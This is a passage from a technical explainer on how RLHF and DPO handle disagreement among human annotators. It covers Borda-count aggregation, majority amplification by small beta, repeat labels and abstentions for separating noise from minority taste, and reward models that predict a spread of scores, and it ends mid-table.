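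The gains on real votes were much smaller. When GPT-4 guessed a likely context for each Chatbot Arena pair from the prompt and the two responses, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response had won, but that higher figure mostly reflects how easy it is to invent a context that justifies a known result. Being able to imagine a context that favors the loser doesn't show that the annotator, or anyone else, was in it.

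### Pooled training ranks responses by Borda count

Most datasets pool their labels, which means that they combine judgements from different people and situations without recording which is which. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what Bradley-Terry training does with them. Write p(a, b) for the share of all labels on the pair that favour response a over response b. The Borda count of a is its average share against all n responses to the prompt:

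$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

In the Borda count, a comparison of a response with itself counts as one half. The theorem is that pooled training gives one response a higher score than another exactly when the first has a higher Borda count. The theorem assumes plenty of data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the lowest possible loss, a small change to any score no longer helps. For the score of response a, this condition works out to

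$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left-hand side is the total of a's shares that the scores predict, and the right-hand side is the actual total, which is n times a's Borda count. Training stops when the two totals are equal for every response. The predicted total grows as r(a) grows, and the list of rivals is the same for every response, so a response with a higher actual total must have a higher score.

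Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the same holds for DPO. With enough data, the implicit rewards follow the order of the Borda counts, so the response with the highest count gains the most probability relative to the reference model. The Borda count is a voting rule, and An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up using it even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

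A known weakness of the rule is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. An annotator who wants short summaries to win, and sees medium ones as the main rival, could lower the medium summaries' count by voting for long ones over them, regardless of which of the two they prefer.

For each person, the Borda count uses only the share of the other responses that they like less. A low-income student who badly needs the Pell Grant information and a richer one who finds it slightly tedious therefore count equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit to users if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The two can differ when a response matters a lot to a few people. Pooled labels don't in general contain enough information to recover the average benefit, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*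 (2025) proves a similar negative result for as few as two annotators and two responses.

The average is not obviously the right goal, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues favour the average but consider the choice social and political, and they note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

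### Short, medium and long summaries

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the Borda count and the average lead to different winners. Three groups of users, equal in size, want summaries of different lengths. The numbers are rewards, which measure how much each group values a summary on the Bradley-Terry scale.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
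| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

When users compare a medium summary with a long one, those who want long summaries choose the medium one with probability σ(1 − 4), or 0.047. Users in the other two groups choose it with probability σ(1 − 0), or 0.731. The average across the three groups is 0.503, so the medium summary narrowly wins. By symmetry, it also beats the short summary with probability 0.503, while short and long tie at 0.5. The medium summary therefore has the highest Borda count, even though its average reward is the lowest.

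The effect on the trained model is large. The pooled labels imply a score gap of only 0.013 between medium and the others, because the strong preferences of the first two groups nearly cancel out. If the reference model wrote all three lengths equally often, a model trained with DPO at a beta of 0.1 would write medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the others 32%. Training on the average reward with the same beta would give 2% medium, 49% short and 49% long.

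A single set of scores fits the pooled labels perfectly, so a developer who checked the reward model's fit to the data would find nothing wrong.

### How the sampled alternatives change the ranking

A response's Borda count also depends on which responses it was compared with. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups assign rewards to three responses. One group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. Response 2 has the highest average reward, at 5, compared with 4.5 for Response 1 and 4 for Response 3.

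Response 2 also beats Response 1 when users compare the two directly, but only 50.2% of the time. Against Response 3, Response 1 wins 57% of comparisons and Response 2 wins 52%, so Response 1 benefits more as Response 3 becomes more common in the dataset. If the other two are equally common, Response 2 ranks first when Response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but Response 1 ranks first when it makes up 4%. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the ranking would depend on the mix of responses even with infinite data.

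This can't happen if a single Bradley-Terry model describes the pooled preferences, because the scores then fit every pair exactly. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from such a model. They take the log-odds of each preference, f(a, b) = log[p(a, b)/p(b, a)], and add them up around a triangle of three responses. If each log-odds is a difference between two scores, the scores cancel and the sum is zero. For the example above it is

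$$f(1,2) + f(2,3) + f(3,1) \approx -0.01 + 0.08 - 0.30 = -0.23$$

Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model can't remove this error, because no set of scores fits all three comparisons. But a sum of zero doesn't show that users agree. In the summary example, the sum is exactly zero even though the groups disagree almost completely.

Shirali and colleagues used 19 surveys by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center to see how often the mix of alternatives matters. They divided participants into Republicans, Democrats and others, and estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often the group chose it. From these rewards they calculated the Borda counts that pairwise comparisons would have produced. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the ranking of answers for 306 of 1,519 questions (20%), and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of the 306 questions,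 shifting less than 23% of the sampled alternatives from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a vehicle. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Changing a fifth of the sampled alternatives changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

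These results show that the problem can occur with realistic opinions but give little evidence of how common it is in preference data. Nobody in the surveys compared two responses, so the researchers inferred the comparisons from a model. For about 80% of the questions, no mix of alternatives changed the ranking. Shirali and colleagues also found that the Borda count and the average reward mostly agreed, possibly because the three groups often gave similar answers. Groups that differ more in their answers would probably produce more conflicts.

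In a separate test, Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user, who wanted long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on the pooled labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward. DPO matched that order for 67.4%. In theory both methods should produce the same ranking, so most of the difference probably comes from how well each was trained.

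### How a small beta enlarges a majority

Even when pooling produces the right ranking, the trained model can favour the top response far more than users do. If a share p of users prefers A and the scores fit this exactly, the ideal DPO solution satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the bread votes and a reference model that writes both answers equally often, this ratio is 70 to 30 at a beta of 1 and about 4,800 to 1, the earlier figure, at a beta of 0.1. The next table shows A's share of the two answers for other majorities, with the same reference model.

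| Users who prefer A | Beta of 1 | Beta of 0.5 | Beta of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this, where the model practically ignores the minority. It can happen even when the reward model's scores match the votes perfectly. They add that beta can sometimes make up for inaccurate scores. For instance, if the gaps between a reward model's scores are too small, a beta below 1 could bring the trained model closer to the real preferences.

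The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model writes A nine times as often as B, a beta of 1 turns a 70% preference for A into 95%. If it writes B nine times as often as A, A ends up with 21%. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two models and found that the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, possibly because the responses differed in length. But these are probabilities of exact texts. A long text is less probable than a short one partly because a long answer can be worded in so many ways, so a model may still write long answers most of the time.

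Their remedy is to drop the reference model and reward variety directly. The model in training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

over the responses it writes. The second term is large for improbable responses, so it pays the model to spread its probability. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, which for the bread answers is 70 to 30, whatever the reference model does.

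Without the reference model, however, nothing discourages nonsense, and one of the models Xiao and colleagues trained answered a question by repeating the word "thank". Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable, was about 2,344 for the small OPT-1.3B model, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. They therefore applied the new term only to responses to which the reference model gives a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

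This version reduced the mismatch between the trained model's choices and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But in the Llama runs with a beta of 1, it also lengthened the average response from 108 to 254 tokens (words or parts of words) and lowered a measure of variety from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to preserve variety. The experiments don't show how much a small beta enlarges a majority, because Xiao and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by beta before using them as the target, so the target itself became more one-sided as beta shrank.

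*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude, and takes a related approach that keeps the reference model. The usual penalty does two jobs, since it rewards variety and also favours text that the reference model finds probable. Beta controls both. Soft Preference Learning, the method in the paper, gives each its own setting. With α for variety and β for closeness to the reference model, the best solution is

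$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\; e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

If α equals β, this is the ordinary solution. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the model gives bread answers A and B in a 70 to 30 split if the reference model writes them equally often. If the reference model writes B nine times as often as A, the share of A falls only to 65%. With that same reference model, A's share would be 21% if both settings were 1 and 99.8% if both were 0.1.

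Matching the vote shares can give fewer users the answer they want. If the model always writes A, seven of the ten users get their preferred answer. If it randomly chooses A 70% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time, only 5.8 do on average (7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3). Random choice mainly helps users who can ask again and pick from several answers. A model that is brief when someone is baking would better serve a baker with dough on their hands, but it can learn this from preference pairs only if they include some sign of who was baking.

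## Whether the data can tell a mistake from a minority taste

The seven-to-three vote on the bread question could come from mistakes, a lasting minority taste or a change of context. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out which of these explanations a set of labels can rule out, and what other data a developer would need to rule out more.

They count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no strict preference as 0. The zeros cover people who find the answers equally good, who can't compare them, or who would rather not say. If one user answered the same question many times, these numbers would have an average. It would be 1 for someone who always prefers A, and 0.4 for someone who picks A 70% of the time and B 30%. Three quantities then describe the question:

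- The average preference, μ, is the mean of these personal averages over all users.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is their variance. It is zero if every user has the same average, and large if users hold firm and opposite preferences.
- The share with no strict preference, α, is how often the answer is 0.

### What forced choices leave open

Most preference datasets are anonymous and contain forced choices. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no strict preference pick at random when they have to choose, so the chance of a vote for A is (1 + μ)/2. The bread votes therefore give an average preference of 0.4. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

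$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

For the bread question, the share of people with no strict preference could be anything from 0 to 60%. Persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.84, although the upper limit falls as that share rises. A million anonymous votes would measure the average preference very precisely but would not narrow these ranges. Any test that uses only such votes to decide between two of the possible explanations will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

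Users with no preference may not pick at random. Suppose 30% of users prefer A, 30% prefer B, and the other 40% have no preference but always pick the longer answer when forced to choose. If A is longer, the vote is again 70 to 30, even though equal numbers prefer each answer. If developers don't know how indifferent people choose, forced choices may not even show which answer more people prefer.

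### Asking the same person again

Asking the same person the same question twice can help a developer tell mistakes from a minority taste. Suppose everyone prefers A but mistakenly chooses B 30% of the time. Two labels from different people then differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Two labels from the same person also differ 42% of the time, because each answer has an independent 30% chance of being a mistake. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 70% of users firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. Labels from two different people still differ 42% of the time, but two labels from the same person never differ.

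The general rule follows from a short calculation. A user with personal average m picks A with probability (1 + m)/2, so two answers from that user differ with probability (1 − m²)/2. Averaged over users, this gives the same-person rate. For two people chosen at random, the rate is (1 − μ²)/2. Subtracting one from the other leaves half the variance of m:

$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

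In the second case the gap is 0.42, so persistent disagreement is 0.84, the highest value that the votes allow.

Telling these two extremes apart takes very little data. If mistakes were the only cause of disagreement, ten people who each answered twice would all repeat their first answer only 0.4% of the time (0.58 to the tenth power). Real questions probably fall somewhere between the extremes, and measuring persistent disagreement to within about 0.1 would take a few hundred repeats, more than anyone will collect for each pair. But the rule also holds for averages over many questions, so a developer could repeat each of several hundred questions once and estimate how much disagreement persists across the dataset.

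### Letting people abstain

Repeat answers don't show what the persistent differences between users are about. Suppose 40% of users firmly prefer A, and the other 60% don't care and toss a coin each time. These users differ persistently, because some always pick A and others don't, but nobody prefers B. The table compares this case with three others that produce the same vote.

| Users | Two people differ | One person differs | Persistent disagreement | Would abstain |
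| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All prefer A, with 30% mistakes | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0% |
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 42% | 0% | 0.84 | 0% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% don't care | 42% | 30% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 70% choose A six times in seven, 30% choose B two times in three | 42% | 30% | 0.23 | 0% |

The last two rows look nearly the same when each person answers twice, though only the last includes a minority that leans towards B. Letting people abstain separates these two rows, but it can't replace asking twice, because nobody abstains in either of the first two rows.

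Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule for developers. Under the rule, a developer asks for more information if many people abstain, personalises if few abstain but disagreement persists, and otherwise treats the disagreement as noise. They tested the rule on simulated questions where the right decision was known but couldn't be inferred from the anonymous votes. With those votes alone, the rule did about as well as guessing. With repeats added, it could identify the questions that called for personalisation but confused the other two kinds. With abstentions added instead, it could identify only the questions that needed more information. With both, it reliably made all three decisions. The simulated annotators followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that real annotators behave this way.

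A single abstain button also merges different reasons for abstaining. Someone may find both answers equally good, or may be unable to choose without knowing whether the reader is baking. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would distinguish these reasons, and the second could help developers find comparisons that depend on hidden context.

### When repeat answers mislead

The rule assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know who the person is, and that their chance of making each choice stays the same. Memory can violate the first assumption. Suppose everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 30% of the time, and half the time people recognise the question and repeat their earlier answer. The rate at which a person's two answers differ falls from 42% to 21%, and the estimate of persistent disagreement rises from 0 to 0.42 because repeated mistakes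 look like firm tastes.

A consistent misreading has the same effect without any memory. Suppose three users in ten misread Answer B every time as saying that the dough doesn't need to rest. Their labels look exactly like a firm preference for B. They would choose A if they read B correctly, so these labels are label noise, but they appear as persistent disagreement when the question is repeated. Saravanan and colleagues accept that their measure picks up any stable difference between people, including different interpretations of the task, and doesn't show whether the difference deserves respect.

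The home baker shows the opposite error. Suppose every user is like the baker and wants the short answer three times out of ten. If the two questions come on unrelated days, one person's answers differ 42% of the time, just as they would with mistakes, and a developer following the rule would treat the votes for B as noise. If both questions come during the same baking session, the answers always match, and the developer would conclude that users have different tastes when they all have the same one. The time between repeats therefore affects whether the person's needs have changed, as well as whether they remember their first answer. Recording what the person was doing would help more than any choice of interval.

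### Linked labels on different questions

Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous labels don't determine how responses rank by average reward across users. Suppose 80% of users prefer A by 1.95 points on the Bradley-Terry scale and 20% prefer B by 10 points. A then wins 70% of the pooled votes, although the average reward favours B by 0.44. If every user preferred A by 0.85 points, the vote would be the same, but the average would favour A.

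They also proved that methods that minimise an average loss over the data, including DPO and ordinary reward-model training, can't use anonymous labels to estimate how much the difference in reward varies between users. Linking two labels from the same person makes an estimate possible. If 70% of users always pick A and the rest always pick B, a random user asked twice picks A both times 70% of the time, whereas two random users both pick A only 49% of the time. The difference, 0.21, is the variance between users in the chance of picking A. It is a quarter of Saravanan and colleagues' persistent disagreement, because their scale runs from −1 to 1, and doubling the width of the scale quadruples the variance. Shirali and colleagues then convert this into a variance in rewards, which is more approximate because they treat the logistic curve as a straight line.

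The two labels from the same person can come from different questions. Shirali and colleagues train a model on such pairs to predict how often the same person would make both choices, then apply it to a question paired with itself. Nobody has to answer a question twice, so remembered answers can't distort the estimate. But the model has to generalise to repeated questions, which are absent from its training data, and a consistent misreading could still look like a taste. Some training losses can use the estimate directly.

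Linked labels don't make strength of preference easy to measure. A user who prefers B by 10 points picks A about once in 22,000 tries, and one who prefers B by 20 points picks it even less often. No realistic number of repeats would distinguish the two users, although the difference between them could decide which answer has the higher average reward.

### Choosing from three responses

A developer who can't tell which labels came from the same person could show each person three responses instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, call this a ternary preference. Each person picks a favourite from the three, with no option for a tie.

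They begin with a case where pairs fail completely. Suppose half of all users like exactly what the other half dislike, and equally strongly. Users then split 50 to 50 on every pair of responses, just as they would if everyone tossed a coin.

The same cancellation happens when users are split less evenly. Suppose 70% of users want long answers and 30% want short ones. In any comparison of two answers, the votes of the 30% cancel those of an equal number who want long answers, so the overall vote is the same as if 40% wanted long answers and 60% picked at random. The table assumes that, for anyone who cares about length, the reward differs by 3 points between long and medium answers and by another 3 between medium and short ones.

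| Choice | 70% want long, 30% want short | 40% want long, 60% pick at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long over medium | 68% | 68% |
| Long over short | 70% | 70% |
| Medium over short | 68% | 68% |
| Long, from all three | 67% | 58% |
| Medium, from all three | 5% | 22% |
| Short, from all three | 29% | 20% |

The two populations give the same pairwise results, but the medium answer is hardly anyone's favourite in the first and gets a fifth of the choices in the second. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that if very many users each make one choice among three answers, those choices are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, even when they are anonymous.

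This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results because it relies on stronger assumptions. Each user's reward has to be a weighted sum of known features of the response, and each user's choices have to vary randomly as the three-response version of the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If indifferent users tend to pick the medium answer, for example, the method will give the wrong result. The responses shown also have to be unrelated to the user's tastes. That is plausible when a developer assigns prompts at random, but much less plausible on a service like Arena, where people write their own prompts.

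Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with statements from a personality questionnaire and three simulated personalities, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. Each simulated user made one choice. When users chose from pairs, a method that sorts users into types while training a separate model for each type reached accuracies of 51.5% and 55.0% for the two opposite personalities. When users chose from three statements, it reached 58.4% for both. With the true types and plenty of data, the accuracies were 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third personality, moving from pairs to three statements lowered accuracy slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Three-way choices therefore helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the accuracies with true types remained. Some of the gain may have come from the extra information in each choice, since picking one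 of three statements rules out two alternatives instead of one.

Many varied pairwise choices from one person can also reveal that person's tastes. But the number of choices needed grows with the number of features in the reward model, so this is impractical for a model with thousands of features.

### Labels that express no preference

All these methods assume that people have some preference to find, or at least know when they have none. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often false. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave practically random answers when asked the same political question at different times. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, so an abstain button will miss some of those who have no preference.

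Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored a model's replies during conversations. They found 44 cases where one person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | Example of one person's scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
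| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms one on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | 14 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task or the person's attention failed | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
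| Genuine preference, possibly not yet settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | 1 | Use for training, and keep differences between people |

Non-attitudes account for 57% of these cases, but their share of all labels may differ because Ghafouri and colleagues examined only scores that had changed. They also classified a changed score as a non-attitude if no one could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so every changed score for a greeting ended up in that category. But the same "you're welcome" can deserve a lower score after bad advice than after good advice, and the person scoring it may have had the advice in mind.

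The distinction between a constructed preference and no preference still matters for training. Someone may find the neutral reply about Kanye balanced one day and evasive the next, and both views are reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. But if the wording of the question or the order of the responses decides the choice, training will teach the model something irrelevant.

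Four proposed checks are meant to tell these cases apart. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the two responses, or compare a person's answers to different items about the same value. For pairwise labels, the first three measure how often the person makes the same choice again, and a rate near 50% suggests that the person has no preference. None of the checks detects people who understand "helpful" differently from others but apply their own meaning consistently.

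Researchers applied the rewording check to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. With only three pairs, though, the result depends heavily on whether the prompts really were equivalent. The rate was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for the reactor prompts.

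### The filter that changes majority judgements

Ghafouri and colleagues' most cited figure comes from a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance expected if the same person's ratings had been grouped at random:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random group of that person's ratings}}$$

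A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. For 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret for several reasons. In the simulation, the filter kept only annotators below the median ratio, which removes half of them, and each majority came from five people. The more detailed results show that the judgement changed on 17 prompts with only the consistent half and on 11 with only the inconsistent half. 17 is not 18.6% of any whole number of prompts, so the figure may combine the two counts. Since keeping only the inconsistent annotators also changes judgements, some of the changes probably come from using a smaller pool. Removing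 a random half would have shown how many. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

The larger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether a person would give the same answer again. Suppose one person rates all five prompts about self-harm 90. Another rates three of them 90 but gives 20 to the two in which someone wants to protect a friend. The first person's ratio is zero. The second person's is much higher, possibly close to 1, even if they would give exactly the same ratings a month later. The filter would keep the first person and could remove the second, whose ratings differ only because they took context into account.

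This filter penalises behaviour that Ghafouri and colleagues reward in their own rewording test. In one pair from that test, both versions ask about household objects that people use for self-injury, but only one says that the user wants to avoid the risks. The researchers expected people to rate that version as less harmful and counted a clear difference in that direction as consistent. But the same difference increases a person's variance within the theme.

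This could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Someone who rates everything on a dangerous theme near 100 will have a low ratio and a high average, while someone who makes exceptions will have a higher ratio and a lower average. Ghafouri and colleagues read the pattern as evidence that unstable judgements are more permissive, but it fits equally well with the idea that people who consider the purpose of a request are more permissive.

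They found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics barely predicted the ratio among 97 annotators, so the filter is less likely to single out a particular demographic group. But a tendency to consider context need not follow demographic lines. They also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. A fairer filter would use actual repeats, with the same wording, purpose and surrounding conversation, and remove people who contradict themselves.

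### How often people repeat their choices

The most useful number for telling a mistake from a minority taste would be how often a person picks the same winner when comparing the same two responses again. Researchers can seldom calculate this from widely used preference datasets because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

Their own figures for PRISM are a poor substitute. They report that the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, or 20%. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies, so in most cases the person was scoring different text. A change in scores also doesn't always change the choice. Someone in a generous mood may raise both scores by 20 points and still prefer the same answer, while a change of two points can reverse a close comparison.

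Knowing how often people reverse their own choices could change how developers treat the data they already have. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, the new labels for Anthropic's pairs differed from the originals 41% of the time. If people reversed their own choices on 10% of the pairs, average persistent disagreement would be 0.62, and most of the conflict would come from stable differences between people. If they reversed 35%, it would be 0.12, and most would come from mistakes, indifference or changes in context.

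Measuring the reversal rate would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget for 10,000 labels. That many repeats would be enough to estimate the overall rate to within about four percentage points. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to judge individual reliability, but that is a small sample for deciding whom to exclude. Someone who reverses one choice in five would typically show between one and seven reversals in 20 repeats.

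## Reward models and training losses that keep disagreement

Suppose a developer has checked, perhaps by asking people twice, that the three votes for the brief bread answer reflect a lasting taste. How training can use those votes depends on what the dataset records about the annotators. Some methods need only a vote count for each pair, while others need to know which labels came from the same person. The most demanding method needs a label on every pair from every type of user.

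### Vote shares

If a dataset has several votes on each pair but no record of who cast them, the simplest change is to train on the share of votes instead of the majority label. With q as the share for A, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{share}} = q\,\mathcal{L}(A \succ B) + (1-q)\,\mathcal{L}(B \succ A)$$

Using the vote split as the training target is label smoothing, except that the votes set the amount of smoothing for each pair. A seven-to-three vote gives a target score gap of 0.85, the same as training on the ten votes as separate labels, and a unanimous vote sets no limit on the gap. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues generally for such targets, called soft labels, because if annotators disagree systematically, the spread of their labels is a better estimate of what people think than any one label.

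Tests of soft labels in text classification have had mixed results. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic comments, reports that soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that soft labels brought no significant improvement on contested posts in a hate-speech dataset, where about 70% of the predictions still matched the majority label. That figure is unsurprising, because a model that must output one label will output the most likely one, even if it has learned the correct share of annotators for each label.

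A reward model has the same limitation. After training on the vote share, it still ranks the detailed answer first, and the three dissenting votes only shrink the gap between the two scores. With a small beta, users who prefer a brief answer may still almost never get one.

### Margins that grow with agreement

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep the single winner and loser but ask for a larger gap between their scores when more people agree:

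$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big), \qquad m = \frac{|n_A - n_B|}{n}$$

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of votes for the two responses, and n is their total. An even split gives a margin of 0, a seven-to-three vote gives 0.4, and a unanimous vote gives 1. Meta's margin for Llama 2 was similar but depended on how strongly an annotator preferred the winner.

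The margin is never negative, so it never makes the push against the loser weaker than in ordinary training. When the two scores are equal, the weight of the step is 0.5 for an evenly split pair, as in ordinary training, but 0.60 for a seven-to-three vote and 0.73 for a unanimous one. Contested pairs therefore lose influence only relative to the others. The margin also does not depend on which response the votes favoured. If ten people prefer A but a misclick records B as the winner, the margin is 1 and training pushes harder in the wrong direction.

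Existing datasets rarely have ten votes per pair, so Padmakumar and colleagues sampled ten judgements for each pair from Llama 3 70B. They compared the reward model's predictions with three annotators' estimates of how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On 106 pairs whose prompts allow several correct answers, the margin raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, the correlation hardly changed (0.802 and 0.799). The predictions and the annotators' estimates are both guesses about what a population would prefer, and ten samples from one model may well agree more often than ten people would.

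A newer method works with a single label per pair, as long as the annotator stated how strong the preference was. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a margin for that strength to DPO and divide the result by a number that depends on the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l - \tau k}{c(x)}\right)$$

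Here k is the stated strength, τ sets the size of the margin, and c(x) is the prompt's scale, which can range from 0.5 to 2. A pair whose gap equals its margin produces a step four times as large at the lowest scale as at the highest. To fit the scale, the researchers train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and have each one score the pairs it did not train on. They then train a small network to predict which prompts tend to have gaps that fit their margins poorly.

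The best version, which also divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, won 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons with DPO on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, with a reward model as judge and ties counted as half. That version differs from DPO in its margin, its scale and its treatment of length, so the win rates alone don't show how much the scale contributed. Khorasani and colleagues also caution that the scale may reflect hard or unclear prompts, or errors of the auxiliary models, rather than uncertainty among annotators. The scale changes only the strength of each training update. A single label still determines which response the update favors, even if some annotators preferred the other one.

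### Scores with a spread

A single score can't show whether people disagree about a response, so in 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores instead. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which measures the spread, and gives A a chance of winning of

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

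where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that penalising responses with a wide spread made the reward model less likely to favour harmful ones.

Knowing only which response won each comparison doesn't determine the spread of rewards. A 70% preference fits a difference in means of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 and a difference of 5.2 with a spread of 10 equally well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this ambiguity by adding coarse quality labels, such as "good" or "bad", for individual responses. A language model or another reward model can supply these labels cheaply, but they then reflect that model's standard of quality.

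Zhang and colleagues had already used a different kind of extra information in 2025, ties and the strength of each preference. Their reward model also predicts a mean and a spread, but it treats the difference between two scores as a tie if it lies within 0.5 of zero, as a slight preference up to 1.5, and as a significant preference beyond that. Because these cut-offs are fixed, the spread affects what share of annotators the model predicts will choose each label. For example, if the difference has a mean of zero and a spread of 0.2, the model predicts that 99% of annotators will call a tie. If the spread is 3, it predicts that 13% will call a tie and 62% will have a significant preference, half of them on each side. Training matches these predicted shares to the labels of all the annotators, and accounts for people giving similar scores to responses they see as similar.

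They also trained a model that predicts how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well these models find contested pairs using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as for single-score models. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy in the table is how often the model scores the annotator's preferred response higher than the other response.

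| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
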